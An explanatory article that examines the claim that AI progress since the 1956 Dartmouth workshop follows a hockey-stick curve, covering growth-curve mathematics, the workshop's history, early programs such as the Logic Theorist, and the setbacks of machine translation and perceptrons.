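# The hockey-stick curve of AI progress since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop

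## What does the hockey-stick claim say?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things for which people need intelligence. Its name dates from the Dartmouth workshop, a 1956 summer meeting of scientists at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. Many accounts of the seventy years since then describe progress as a hockey-stick curve, which stays nearly flat for a long time and then rises steeply.

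The World Economic Forum's *A short history of AI in 10 landmark moments* (2024) says that AI progressed slowly until recent years, with its computing power doubling roughly every 20 months, but that by 2024 it was "getting twice as powerful every six months". The usability expert Jakob Nielsen, in *The 80-Year History of AI* (2026), describes eighty years of slow progress, with disappointments and "AI winters" (periods when funding and interest fell sharply). Advances built up over that time as computing grew. *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years* (Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues, 2026) sums up the usual account as "a long preamble followed by a revolution beginning around 2012".

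### Three claims in one picture

The picture combines three claims: that progress was slow for decades, that it has recently become steep, and that the steep part will continue.

Most of the practical interest is in the projection. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in an essay reported by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) in January that if the exponential continues, AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years. He said its continuation was "not certain" but had a decade-long record behind it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he argued that one or two more years of the same scaling would probably be enough to produce what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

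The three claims need different evidence, and each can be true when the others are false. If a quantity grows slowly for decades, rises steeply and then levels off, the slow start and the steep rise are both real but the projection is wrong. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), the physicist Theodore Modis gives the example of cumulative US oil production. An exponential curve fitted the figures from 1859 to 1951 about as well as a curve with a ceiling did, but its fit got steadily worse after 1951. A forecaster who extended the exponential curve in 1951 would have overshot despite having 92 years of good data.

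A projection can also succeed with no long flat stretch before it. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore had five data points on how many components a chip held when the cost per component was lowest. The number was doubling about every year. Moore extended the trend for ten years, to 65,000 components in 1975, though in the passage that EEJournal quotes he called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain". According to the Computer History Museum's page *1965*, the industry kept to his projection. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years. People quote this trend, known as Moore's law, with doubling times of 12, 18 or 24 months and often apply it to computer speed, but it began as a statement about the number of components on a chip.

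In the remaining, less obvious case, recent growth can look far steeper than early growth even though the percentage rate has never changed. Writing out the possible shapes of growth helps show why.

### Four shapes of growth

In the formulas below, x is the quantity on the chart, t is the time since the start and x₀ is the starting value.

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period:

x = x₀ + k·t

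A worker who puts aside 100 dollars a month has savings that grow in this way (k = 100).

Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period:

x = x₀ · 2^(t/T)

Here T is the doubling time. The increase in any year is proportional to the amount already there, as with a bank balance at a fixed rate of interest. The computer scientist Ed Felten gives three examples in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*. A balance that earns 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, and an economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23. Moore's law, taken as a doubling every 18 months, amounts to growth of about 60% a year. In general, a quantity that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) each year, which is 2 for a doubling time of 12 months, 4 for six months and 16 for three months.

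In faster-than-exponential growth the doubling time keeps shrinking. The simplest formula is a hyperbola:

x = A / (t* − t)

where A is a constant and t* is a fixed future date. The quantity doubles whenever the time left until t* halves, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and at t* the formula gives infinity. Milder versions never reach infinity. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, described a "double" exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. He plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

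Researchers disagree about how common this shape is. Felten wrote that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in a comment under the Princeton CITP post that the human population had done so over the long run, with growth rates that rose from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. His example is a good one, though he added that growth rates can't keep rising indefinitely. The doubling time in Kurzweil's trend has not kept shrinking, at least for the chips that now matter most to AI. *Trends in AI* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, puts the doubling time of AI chip performance per dollar since 2023 at 1.7 years.

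An S-curve, or logistic curve, has a ceiling:

x = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

M is the ceiling, a sets the steepness and t₀ is the date of the midpoint. Growth depends on both the current size of the quantity and how far it is below the ceiling, so it is slow at the start and at the end. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, t₀, where the quantity is half its ceiling.

Long before t₀, the formula reduces to M·e^(a(t − t₀)), an ordinary exponential with a doubling time of about 0.69/a. It is therefore hard to tell from the early part of an S-curve that growth will slow. Modis calculates that the matching exponential is only 15% above the S-curve when the quantity reaches 13% of its ceiling, a gap that is easy to miss in noisy data.

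### Logarithmic axes and orders of magnitude

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios rather than equal amounts, as they would on an ordinary axis, so the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much space as the step from 10 to 100. A factor of ten is called an order of magnitude, and a doubling is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. Moore used a logarithmic axis in his 1965 chart.

The four shapes are easy to tell apart on such a chart if the record is long enough. Exponential growth is a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. Linear growth rises more and more slowly, since a fixed yearly addition is a shrinking percentage of the total. Faster-than-exponential growth bends upward. An S-curve starts straight and then flattens.

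Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. This is equivalent to doubling every 5.2 months, or growing by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

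### A doubling every 21 months since 1956

Suppose a quantity started at 1 at the beginning of 1956 and doubled every 21 months until the beginning of 2026. It would grow at a constant rate of 49% a year. Over those 70 years, or 840 months, it would double 40 times and reach 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion.

| Date | Doublings since 1956 | Multiple of the 1956 value | Share of the 2026 value |
|---|---|---|---|
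| Mid-1973 | 10 | 1,024 | a billionth |
| Start of 1991 | 20 | 1.05 million | a millionth |
| Mid-2008 | 30 | 1.07 billion | 0.1% |
| Spring 2017 | 35 | 34 billion | 3% |
| Mid-2022 | 38 | 275 billion | 25% |
| Spring 2024 | 39 | 550 billion | 50% |
| Start of 2026 | 40 | 1.1 trillion | 100% |

On an ordinary chart ten centimetres tall, the curve in mid-2008 is a tenth of a millimetre above the bottom, about the thickness of a fine pen line, so the billionfold growth of the previous 52 years is invisible. The curve rises clearly off the bottom around 2017, and half of the total rise falls in the last 21 months. Any quantity that keeps doubling follows this pattern. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) write in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that each doubling adds as much as the whole previous history combined.

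The apparent corner around 2017 depends on the year the chart ends. A chart of the same quantity drawn in 1991 would have shown a millionfold rise, half of it since the spring of 1989, and the curve would have appeared to start rising around 1982. A chart drawn in 2061 would put the corner in the early 2050s and show everything up to today as flat. Moving s years along an exponential with doubling time T multiplies every value by the same constant, 2^(s/T), and a change of vertical scale cancels that constant, so the curve has the same shape at every point. A longer record makes the corner look sharper because the last few doublings fill a smaller part of the horizontal axis.

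Kurzweil wrote in *Reinventing humanity* that growth turns explosive "beyond the knee of the curve". Modis replied that exponentials have no knees, and that the apparent knee moves when the vertical scale changes. Kevin Kelly made a similar point on his blog, The Technium, writing that the take-off on such a chart always seems to be happening just about now. Modis himself goes on to use "knee" in a more defensible sense, to mean the time when a growing quantity begins to have serious effects on society. But that date depends on what society is sensitive to. Kurzweil gives the example of the internet, which grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years during the 1980s without the public noticing. A decade later it quadrupled in two years again, from 20 million to 80 million, and the effect was conspicuous.

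A curve is therefore evidence that the growth rate rose only if it bends upward on a logarithmic axis, not if it merely looks flat and then steep on an ordinary one. The quantity in the table forms a straight line on a logarithmic axis from 1956 to 2026.

In the World Economic Forum's figures, the growth rate abruptly more than triples, from a doubling every 20 months (0.18 orders of magnitude a year) to a doubling every six months (0.60). If those figures are right, compounding alone cannot explain the history, and some change in the world must have raised the rate. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, disagrees in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), writing that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve". An abrupt change of rate and a single smooth exponential look much alike on a chart with an ordinary linear scale.

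### What is on the vertical axis

A hockey-stick curve needs a quantity to plot, and "AI progress" could refer to several. They fall into three groups: the inputs to AI, such as computing and money; the scores of AI systems on tests; and the effects of AI on the world, such as output, revenue and jobs. The title of Mollick (2026), *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, doesn't specify which of these is growing exponentially. The World Economic Forum's summary switches from one group to another. It starts with a doubling of computing power, which is an input, and ends with AI that is "twice as powerful", which sounds like a claim about what AI can achieve.

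The choice can change the shape. While training compute grows fivefold a year, the capabilities index of Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one score, has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. The two findings are compatible. Suppose that a score S rises by a fixed number of points, b, for every tenfold increase in computing, C:

S = a + b · log₁₀(C)

If C grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, S rises by 0.7·b points a year. The input C then grows exponentially while the output S grows linearly, so both descriptions of the same models are correct.

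A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which allows researchers to compare models. Scores cannot go below zero or above 100%, so models that keep improving will eventually trace something like an S-curve on any single benchmark, whether or not their ability is levelling off. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (2026), argues that scores can rank models but cannot measure the distance between them, just as a pupil with six answers right out of ten is not 50% better at mathematics than a pupil with four. Progress across the same models looks linear on Epoch AI's index and exponential when measured by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The essay treats these as the same progress plotted on two different vertical scales.

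That argument counts against any claim about how many times more capable AI has become. For instance, O'Neill and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the length of tasks that models could complete between 2019 and 2025, which doubled about every seven months. They concluded that AI systems become over three times more capable each year and would be roughly 5,000 times more capable than the 2023 model GPT-4 by 2030. The arithmetic is sound for task length, but it doesn't show that a task twice as long takes twice the capability. O'Neill and colleagues also leave open whether the trend applies to real-world tasks.

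Measuring effects on the world avoids some of this trouble, since a dollar or a job has a meaning outside the test. These effects can also diverge from benchmark scores. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths projected from benchmarks at an 80% success rate with figures at the same rate from real work inside OpenAI and Google. The projected lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

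Even a clear bend in one of these quantities would not show what caused it. Franco and colleagues ask whether the recent acceleration is "a change in kind or a change in budget", and they doubt that benchmark curves can answer this. Progress from a bigger budget lasts as long as the money does, while a better method may keep producing gains or may stop. Whether the steep part can continue therefore depends on which quantities bent, when and why.

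## What happened at Dartmouth in 1956?

The hockey-stick account covers seventy years, beginning with a summer project that John McCarthy, a young assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth, thought up in 1955. He had been interested in intelligent machines since 1948, when, as a graduate student, he heard speakers at a symposium in California compare the computer with the brain. Over the next few years he tried two mathematical approaches, but neither satisfied him. In the summer of 1955 he took a job at an IBM laboratory in Poughkeepsie, New York, and decided to work on the problem full time by programming computers.

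### A name that avoided cybernetics

In 1952 McCarthy and Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, began collecting papers for a book on the theory of machines. Shannon wanted a modest title with no hint of machine intelligence, and the book came out as *Automata Studies*. McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian, and few dealt with making machines behave intelligently. McCarthy (1987) recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* that he therefore wanted "to nail the flag to the mast" when he named the summer project, and chose "artificial intelligence". He vaguely remembered coming across the phrase before, but nobody had found an earlier use by the time he wrote.

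The name also kept the project apart from cybernetics. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, had coined that word for the science of control and communication in animals and machines. Much of the work in cybernetics concerned feedback, in which a machine measures the result of its own action and corrects itself. McCarthy thought the emphasis on analogue feedback was misguided. In his review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a book of essays on the field by philosophers and sociologists, he also gave a more personal reason, saying he did not want to have to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

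McCarthy had heard that a summer study on a defence topic by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, was a success, and he modelled the meeting on it. He thought that several people working full time on intelligent machines for a summer might make progress. In June 1955 he and Shannon put the idea to Robert Morison, who directed biological and medical research at the Rockefeller Foundation. Morison was very unsure that the foundation would pay for it, according to Grace Solomonoff in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, a history based on the notes and letters of her husband Ray and other participants.

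### The proposal of 31 August 1955

McCarthy wrote *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955) with Shannon, Marvin Minsky of Harvard and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM. They asked for money for ten men to spend two months at Dartmouth. The study would rest on the conjecture that learning and every other part of intelligence could in principle be described so exactly that a machine could simulate it. They expected a significant advance on at least one of their problems if a carefully chosen group worked together for a summer.

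They requested $13,500. Most of it was for salaries: $1,200 for each of six faculty-level participants and $700 for each of two graduate students. Bell and IBM would pay their own people. The rest was for travel, rent, a secretary and contingencies, though the items add up to only $13,000. The foundation granted $7,500. Morison explained in a letter that his colleagues found "mathematical models for thought" hard to grasp clearly, and that this suggested "a modest gamble for exploring a new approach".

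The application gave a paragraph to each of seven topics.

1. Automatic computers. In 1955 programmers still wrote instructions at close to the level of the machine's own operations, and IBM's Fortran language was not quite ready even a year later. The organisers allowed that existing computers might be too slow and too small to simulate many higher functions of the brain. But they thought the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".
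2. Programming a computer to use a language. They speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words by rules of reasoning and conjecture. To form a generalisation would then mean admitting a new word, with rules that connect sentences containing it to other sentences. Nobody had made this idea precise or worked out an example.
3. Neuron nets. These were networks of simplified, hypothetical nerve cells, the ancestors of the neural networks in today's AI. The question was how to arrange the cells so that they would form concepts. Several groups had partial results, and the organisers wanted more theory.
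4. The size of a calculation. A machine that can check an answer can solve a problem by trying every possible answer in turn, but this is inefficient. To compare it with better methods, researchers needed a measure of how complex a calculation is. Computer scientists now call this subject complexity theory.
5. Self-improvement. A truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself. The organisers mentioned that schemes for this existed, without describing one.
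6. Abstractions. They proposed to classify the kinds of abstraction and to work out how a machine could form them from sensory and other data.
7. Randomness and creativity. Perhaps creative thinking differs from merely competent thinking by an injection of randomness, with intuition to guide it. They called this conjecture attractive but "clearly incomplete".

The first item matters for the later history because many explanations of the recent rise begin with the growth of computing. If the main obstacle was a lack of good programs, faster computers alone would not have brought much progress.

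### Four organisers, four research plans

Each of the four attached a statement of what he himself hoped to do, and the statements have little in common.

Minsky, a junior fellow in mathematics and neurology, had built a small learning machine out of artificial nerve cells in 1950, as an undergraduate, and had written his Princeton doctoral thesis on neural nets and models of the brain. He observed that a machine that learns by trial and error is not difficult to design, but that in a complicated environment it learns very slowly unless it can abstract from what it senses. He proposed to give it abstractions of its own actions as well, and to pair the two kinds so that it could predict how an action would change what it sensed. The machine would gradually build an internal model of its surroundings and try out solutions in it before acting. Its behaviour would look clever, even "imaginative".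 Minsky hoped to have a design close to the programming stage by the summer.

Shannon had founded information theory, the mathematics of sending messages reliably through noise. He had also proposed a chess program in 1950 and built a mechanical mouse that searched a maze. He suggested two topics for the workshop and warned that he might not be able to stay for the full two months. The first was to apply information theory to computers and brains. A suitable design can compute reliably with unreliable parts, just as a code can get a message through a noisy channel, and Shannon wanted to know how much redundancy this takes. The second was to study brains and environments in matched pairs, starting with a very simple environment and a model brain that could adapt to it, then gradually making both more complex. This differed from the usual approach to mechanical intelligence, which started with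 its most advanced forms, such as proving theorems or playing chess.

Rochester was IBM's manager of information research and one of the two engineers chiefly responsible for the IBM 701, a large computer then in wide use. His group had been simulating nerve cells on IBM machines to test a theory of how the brain forms concepts. The group had learned something about nerve nets but had not found a way to solve problems that need originality, which he wanted to study. He argued that randomness could not produce originality unless some kind of foresight guided it. If a computer executed a random number as an instruction once in every 10,000 steps, he wrote, the result would probably be chaos until it hit a stop instruction.

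McCarthy planned to construct an artificial language for computers. English lets people state an argument briefly, make conjectures and refer to themselves, and no existing formal language did all of this. He hoped that a programmer could use a language that did to get a machine to learn to play games well.

### Eight weeks in Hanover

The workshop ran from about 18 June to 17 August 1956, on the top floor of the Dartmouth mathematics department. In May, McCarthy had told Morison to expect eleven people, six of them for the whole period. Two of those six never came. Rochester was busy with IBM's new 704 computer and sent a student, Trenchard More, in his place for three weeks. Only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff stayed throughout. Solomonoff worked for a research company in New York, and Minsky had recommended him partly because he constantly filled notebooks with other people's ideas.

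Those notebooks are now one of the main records of the summer. Ray Solomonoff listed twenty people who came at some point, including the mathematician John Nash and the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. Many stayed for a day or less, and three to eight people met on a typical day. Trenchard More took attendance for two weeks. In the first, from 16 to 20 July, Minsky was away and More counted four people: McCarthy, Solomonoff, a visitor called Tom Etter, and himself.

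Usually one person led a discussion of his own work. On 23 July Ashby described the homeostat, an electromechanical device that kept changing its own connections until it reached a stable state. The note-takers wrote down two weaknesses. The time it needed rose exponentially with the number of units, and it had no memory, so if it learned task A and then task B, relearning A took as long as learning it the first time. Arthur Samuel of IBM talked about his checkers program on 6 August, and two days later Alex Bernstein, also of IBM, presented a chess program he was still building. McCarthy responded to Bernstein's program by inventing what became known as alpha-beta pruning, but Bernstein was not convinced. With this method, the program stops examining a line of play once it finds a reply that makes the line worse than an alternative it already has.

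On 7 August McCarthy tried to interest the group in chess as a joint project. Ray Solomonoff noted that Shannon was interested but doubted its relevance, Rochester would go along "if there is nothing better", and Minsky was strongly against it because he wanted to work on geometry. The group never settled on a joint project.

McCarthy gave slightly different explanations for this over the years. In *The Dartmouth Workshop*, McCarthy (2006) mentioned that the Rockefeller Foundation had given only half the money, but said the main reason was that the participants all had their own research plans and "weren't much deflected from them". The second explanation is more convincing, because McCarthy had written in 1987 that he did not believe the group even spent all of the $7,500. (He misremembered the request as $15,000.) The timing hurt more than the size of the grant, since it came through in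 December, when most people already had firm plans for the summer.

Little was published afterwards. McCarthy had promised a report to a mailing list of people interested in the subject but never produced one. He also missed the deadline to include several of the group's papers in the proceedings of an engineering symposium that September. Ray Solomonoff privately judged that the project "wasn't very suggestive", and he counted among its benefits an idea of "how poor most thought in this field is". Trenchard More, who listed many participants as influences on his own work, was much more positive.

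Some work grew out of the discussions. Minsky suggested that a program for proving geometry theorems could save effort by attempting only statements that were true in a diagram. Rochester took the idea back to IBM and gave it to a new employee, Herbert Gelernter, who had a working prover by 1959. Advising on that project led McCarthy to design Lisp, which was AI's main programming language for decades. Ray Solomonoff circulated a paper on machines that learn by induction. Minsky credited the paper with turning him away from neural nets and towards programs that manipulate symbols. A remark McCarthy made that summer helped lead Solomonoff to his later mathematical theory of prediction.

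### How the Logic Theorist searched for proofs

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, whom McCarthy called the "stars of the show", came for only a few days. With Cliff Shaw, a programmer at RAND, they had designed the Logic Theorist, a program to prove theorems in propositional logic, the logic of "not", "or" and "if ... then". They took the theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic.

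A proof in that system starts from a few axioms and reaches new statements by a few permitted steps. A computer could in principle generate every possible proof, shortest first, until it proved the wanted theorem. But the number of proofs grows so quickly with their length that it would almost never reach the theorem. In *The Logic Theory Machine*, Newell and Simon (1956) instead relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that shorten a search without guaranteeing success, and modelled them on how people solve problems. The word "heuristic" was unfamiliar enough that the participants looked it up in a dictionary one afternoon at Dartmouth.

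The program worked backwards from the theorem, using these methods:

- Substitution. It looked for an axiom or an already proved theorem that would turn into the target once it replaced the variables and rewrote the connectives according to their definitions.
- Detachment. To prove B, it looked for a known statement of the form "A implies B" and made A its new problem.
- Chaining. To prove "A implies C", it looked for a known statement "A implies B" and made "B implies C" its new problem, or did the same from the other end.

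The program added each new problem to a list and worked on it in the same way, so the search branched like a tree. Further rules cut off branches that looked unpromising. When a branch reached a statement the program had already stored as true, the path back to the theorem was the proof.

A short example is theorem 2.01 of *Principia*, which states that if p implies not-p, then not-p. It needs only substitution:

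(A ∨ A) → A  (an axiom: if A or A, then A)

(¬p ∨ ¬p) → ¬p  (put not-p in place of A)

(p → ¬p) → ¬p  (in *Principia*, "p implies q" is short for "not-p or q")

In January 1956 Simon told his students that he and Newell had invented a thinking machine over Christmas, but they had only worked through its operation on paper. Their report of 15 June, three days before the workshop opened, is also a specification rather than a description of a running program. Shaw eventually got the program to run on RAND's computer, where it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia* and found a better proof of theorem 2.85 than the published one. History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program* compares its performance to that of a talented mathematician, which is generous, since these theorems are elementary. The historian Thomas Haigh, in Communications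 of the ACM's *Conjoined Twins*, notes that the same techniques worked startlingly well on textbook logic but disappointed when Newell and Simon extended them to other problems.

### Did the meeting found the field?

On its page for the *"What Must Remain Human?" Conference*, an anniversary event in October 2026, Dartmouth states that the 1956 project "launched the field of artificial intelligence".

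AI research began before the Dartmouth workshop. By McCarthy's own account, Newell and Simon started the first continuous work on AI in 1954. In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing had argued in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that the way to make machines think was to program digital computers. In 1943, the neurologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts had described nerve cells as switches that carry out logical operations.

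The Macy Foundation had also sponsored a series of conferences on cybernetics between 1946 and 1953, where the relation of brains to computers was a central topic. In London, a group of young scientists first met to discuss cybernetics in September 1949 and soon became the Ratio Club. Ashby, a founding member, wrote in his journal that the group admitted "no professors and only young people", as Husbands and Holland report in *The Ratio Club*.

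Dartmouth's largest rival as the starting point of AI is a conference on calculating machines and human thought, held in Paris in January 1951 and also funded with Rockefeller money. About 270 people attended, including Wiener, McCulloch and Ashby, compared with about twenty at Dartmouth. A Communications of the ACM article on the Paris conference suggests that it could count as the first major conference on artificial intelligence. Speakers gave 38 presentations on new computers, numerical methods and the nervous system, and one man showed a chess-playing machine that his father had built in 1911.

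IEEE Spectrum's *Cybernetics, Computer Design, and a Meeting of the Minds* (2021) calls the Paris conference influential. Carpenter (2018), in *A Meeting that Missed its Mark*, found few useful outcomes apart from a successful popular book, though the conference helped establish numerical computing in French universities. He blames language difficulties, mixed objectives and, above all, a failure to see what stored-program computers had changed. Most of the talks comparing machines with brains were about simple circuits and feedback devices. Neither Turing nor Shannon attended, and only one speaker seems to have mentioned Turing, in passing.

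McCarthy also claimed that the idea of programming computers, rather than building special machines, first received public emphasis at Dartmouth. Turing had published the idea six years earlier, but few people had read his paper. In about 1979, McCarthy asked a panel of pioneers who had read it early in their AI work, and nobody had. Dartmouth may therefore have done more than Turing's paper to spread the idea among the people who went on to build the field.

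The workshop's clearest contribution was the name "artificial intelligence". McCarthy thought the main thing to come out of the summer was "the concept of artificial intelligence as a branch of science". When he and Minsky asked MIT for a laboratory in the spring of 1958, they met with enthusiasm "rather than with a blank stare". Newell and Simon kept using "complex information processing" for some years before accepting the new term.

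The proposal also set an agenda, although the field soon narrowed it. According to Haigh, AI's leaders in the 1960s drew firm boundaries that excluded some approaches inherited from cybernetics and the study of automata. An influential collection of papers from 1963 defined the central topics as game playing, theorem proving, answering questions, recognising patterns, learning and decision making. Neural nets, the third topic in the 1955 proposal, attracted far fewer citations than symbolic methods in the 1970s and 1980s.

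The participants became the leaders of AI in the United States. McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon founded the country's three main AI centres, at MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University. All four were among the eleven people who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in its first decade. But it is hard to credit the workshop with this, because McCarthy and Minsky had already worked together under Shannon at Bell Labs in 1952, and Newell and Simon, who stayed only a few days, were already pursuing their own programme.

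In 1956, therefore, the field got its name and a network of researchers became visible. No measured quantity is known to have changed that year. A chart of AI progress could just as reasonably start in 1943 or 1950, and Nielsen's history covers eighty years rather than seventy. An earlier start lengthens the flat part of the curve but adds no information about the steep part.

### Is artificial intelligence one thing?

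The name "artificial intelligence" may also hide how little the things it covers have in common. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that it was "a marketing term" from the beginning. She says the organisers needed a name that would group their diverse problems, appeal to a funder and set their work apart from Wiener's. She adds that calling their central claim a conjecture let them proceed as if it were true without defending it or defining "learning" and "intelligence".

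In Bender's view, the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. It now covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate, transcribe speech, recommend products, match photographs of faces and generate text. These are separate systems built for different purposes, but the shared name suggests that a single technology does all of this and can therefore learn as flexibly as a person. If she is right, better data cannot fix the hockey-stick curve, because a curve of "AI progress" would combine the histories of unrelated technologies.

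The name "artificial intelligence" was partly salesmanship. McCarthy admitted that he chose it to stay clear of Wiener, and it did help at MIT. It was less effective as a pitch to the Rockefeller Foundation, which granted little more than half of the money requested. McCarthy said he also wanted the name to focus the participants on intelligent behaviour, which most papers in *Automata Studies* had not done.

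There is a reasonable case for treating AI as one field even though its methods differ. Medicine includes surgery and vaccines, which have little in common except their purpose. In the note to his 1956 mailing list, McCarthy stated AI's purpose as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. Haigh agrees with Bender that AI began as a brand, but he also says its researchers shared the task of programming computers to do things that humans did well and computers did badly. Bender herself writes that the field can be understood as a search for methods that generalise across many tasks.

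That search has since weakened her point about separate systems. A single large language model now translates, answers questions and writes programs, and people mostly mean models of this kind when they describe the recent rise. Her objection is stronger against the long flat part of the curve, where a checkers program, a theorem prover and a neural net shared no code or methods.

A field defined by what computers do badly also shrinks whenever they improve. Chess programs on phones can beat grandmasters, and Haigh remarks that people responded by agreeing that chess does not need intelligence. Counting only the work still called AI therefore understates the progress computers made in the early decades.

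## Was progress really slow between 1956 and 2010?

The founders of AI wanted machines that could match people at every kind of intellectual work, and several expected them within a generation. By that standard, progress over the next half-century was slow. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, a reply to a hostile official survey from 1973, McCarthy conceded that AI research had been "only moderately successful". He thought it had made solid progress faster than most social sciences but slower than many physical sciences.

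### Why small successes did not grow

Most early AI programs, like the Logic Theorist, searched through possible sequences of steps until they found one that solved the problem. The number of sequences multiplies with every extra step, which researchers call combinatorial explosion.

Suppose a program can choose among ten actions at each step, so there are 10ⁿ possible sequences of n steps. If checking a sequence takes 1,000 instructions, a computer that runs a million instructions a second, as a good laboratory machine did in the 1970s, can check 1,000 sequences a second.

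| Steps in the solution | Sequences to check | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 1 second |
| 5 | 100,000 | under 2 minutes |
| 8 | 100 million | 28 hours |
| 10 | 10 billion | 116 days |
| 15 | 10¹⁵ | 32,000 years |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 3 billion years |

A program that works well on a demonstration problem with a five-step answer is useless on a problem with a twenty-step answer. Faster hardware helps very little, since a computer a thousand times faster gets only three steps further in the same time.

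Heuristics help more. If a rule of thumb discards seven of the ten actions at every step, a ten-step solution takes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 checks, or one minute instead of 116 days. But twenty steps still take 40 days and thirty steps take 6,500 years, so heuristics delay the combinatorial explosion without preventing it. McCarthy pointed out that AI researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning, but he admitted that some of them had briefly expected too much from general-purpose heuristics in theorem proving.

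Complexity theory, one of the topics in the 1955 Dartmouth proposal, later explained why researchers had found no clever shortcut. Many central problems in planning, game playing and reasoning proved to be NP-complete or harder. An answer to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but every method known at the time for finding one could take vastly longer as the problem grew. Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM) that this dashed hopes of an ingenious breakthrough and left researchers with methods that worked only in some cases.

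Researchers at MIT responded by restricting their programs to very small, simplified worlds. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, from his 1971 thesis, dealt only with a simulated table of coloured blocks and a simulated robot arm. Within that "microworld" it obeyed typed commands, worked out what pronouns referred to and answered questions about its own actions. Its printed dialogue attracted great attention, but Winograd later said that he had scripted it carefully and that the program was never reliable even among the blocks, according to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. Hopes of extending its techniques to ordinary language were not met.

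Understanding ordinary language also requires knowledge of the world. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh recalls the sentences "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana" from his student days. A program can parse both correctly only if it can tell that fruit flies exist and time flies do not. Nobody knew how many such facts a program would need, or how to write them all down.

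### The end of money for machine translation

Translation was the first field to lose its funding over this. In the 1950s the US government paid for a large effort to translate Russian scientific writing by computer. According to Brian Hayes's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (American Scientist, 2012), the simplest programs replaced each word with its equivalent from a bilingual dictionary, an approach that researchers eventually dismissed as useless.

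In 1966 a scientific panel called ALPAC reported on machine translation research to its sponsors, the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA. It found that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, quotes this finding from a standard textbook, which adds that the government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects.

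### What *Perceptrons* proved

Neural nets lost their support a few years later. The best known was the Mark I Perceptron, a machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built with US Navy money in the late 1950s. Its 400-pixel camera fed 512 adjustable weights, which drove eight outputs. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and switches an output on if the total exceeds a threshold. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are right.

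In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert proved that some simple patterns are beyond such a machine however long it trains. The smallest example has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and asks for an output of 1 when exactly one of them is 1. With weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold θ, the four cases require:

0 ≤ θ  (both inputs 0, output off)

w₁ > θ  (only input 1 on, output on)

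w₂ > θ  (only input 2 on, output on)

w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ  (both inputs on, output off)

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the last line, so no weights satisfy all four.

The book's general theorems cover larger machines, in which fixed detectors look at parts of a picture and pass their results to the adjustable weights. Such a machine can tell whether the number of lit pixels is odd or even only if at least one detector looks at all the pixels. Telling whether a figure is all in one piece requires detectors that look at more pixels as pictures get larger, with no upper limit.

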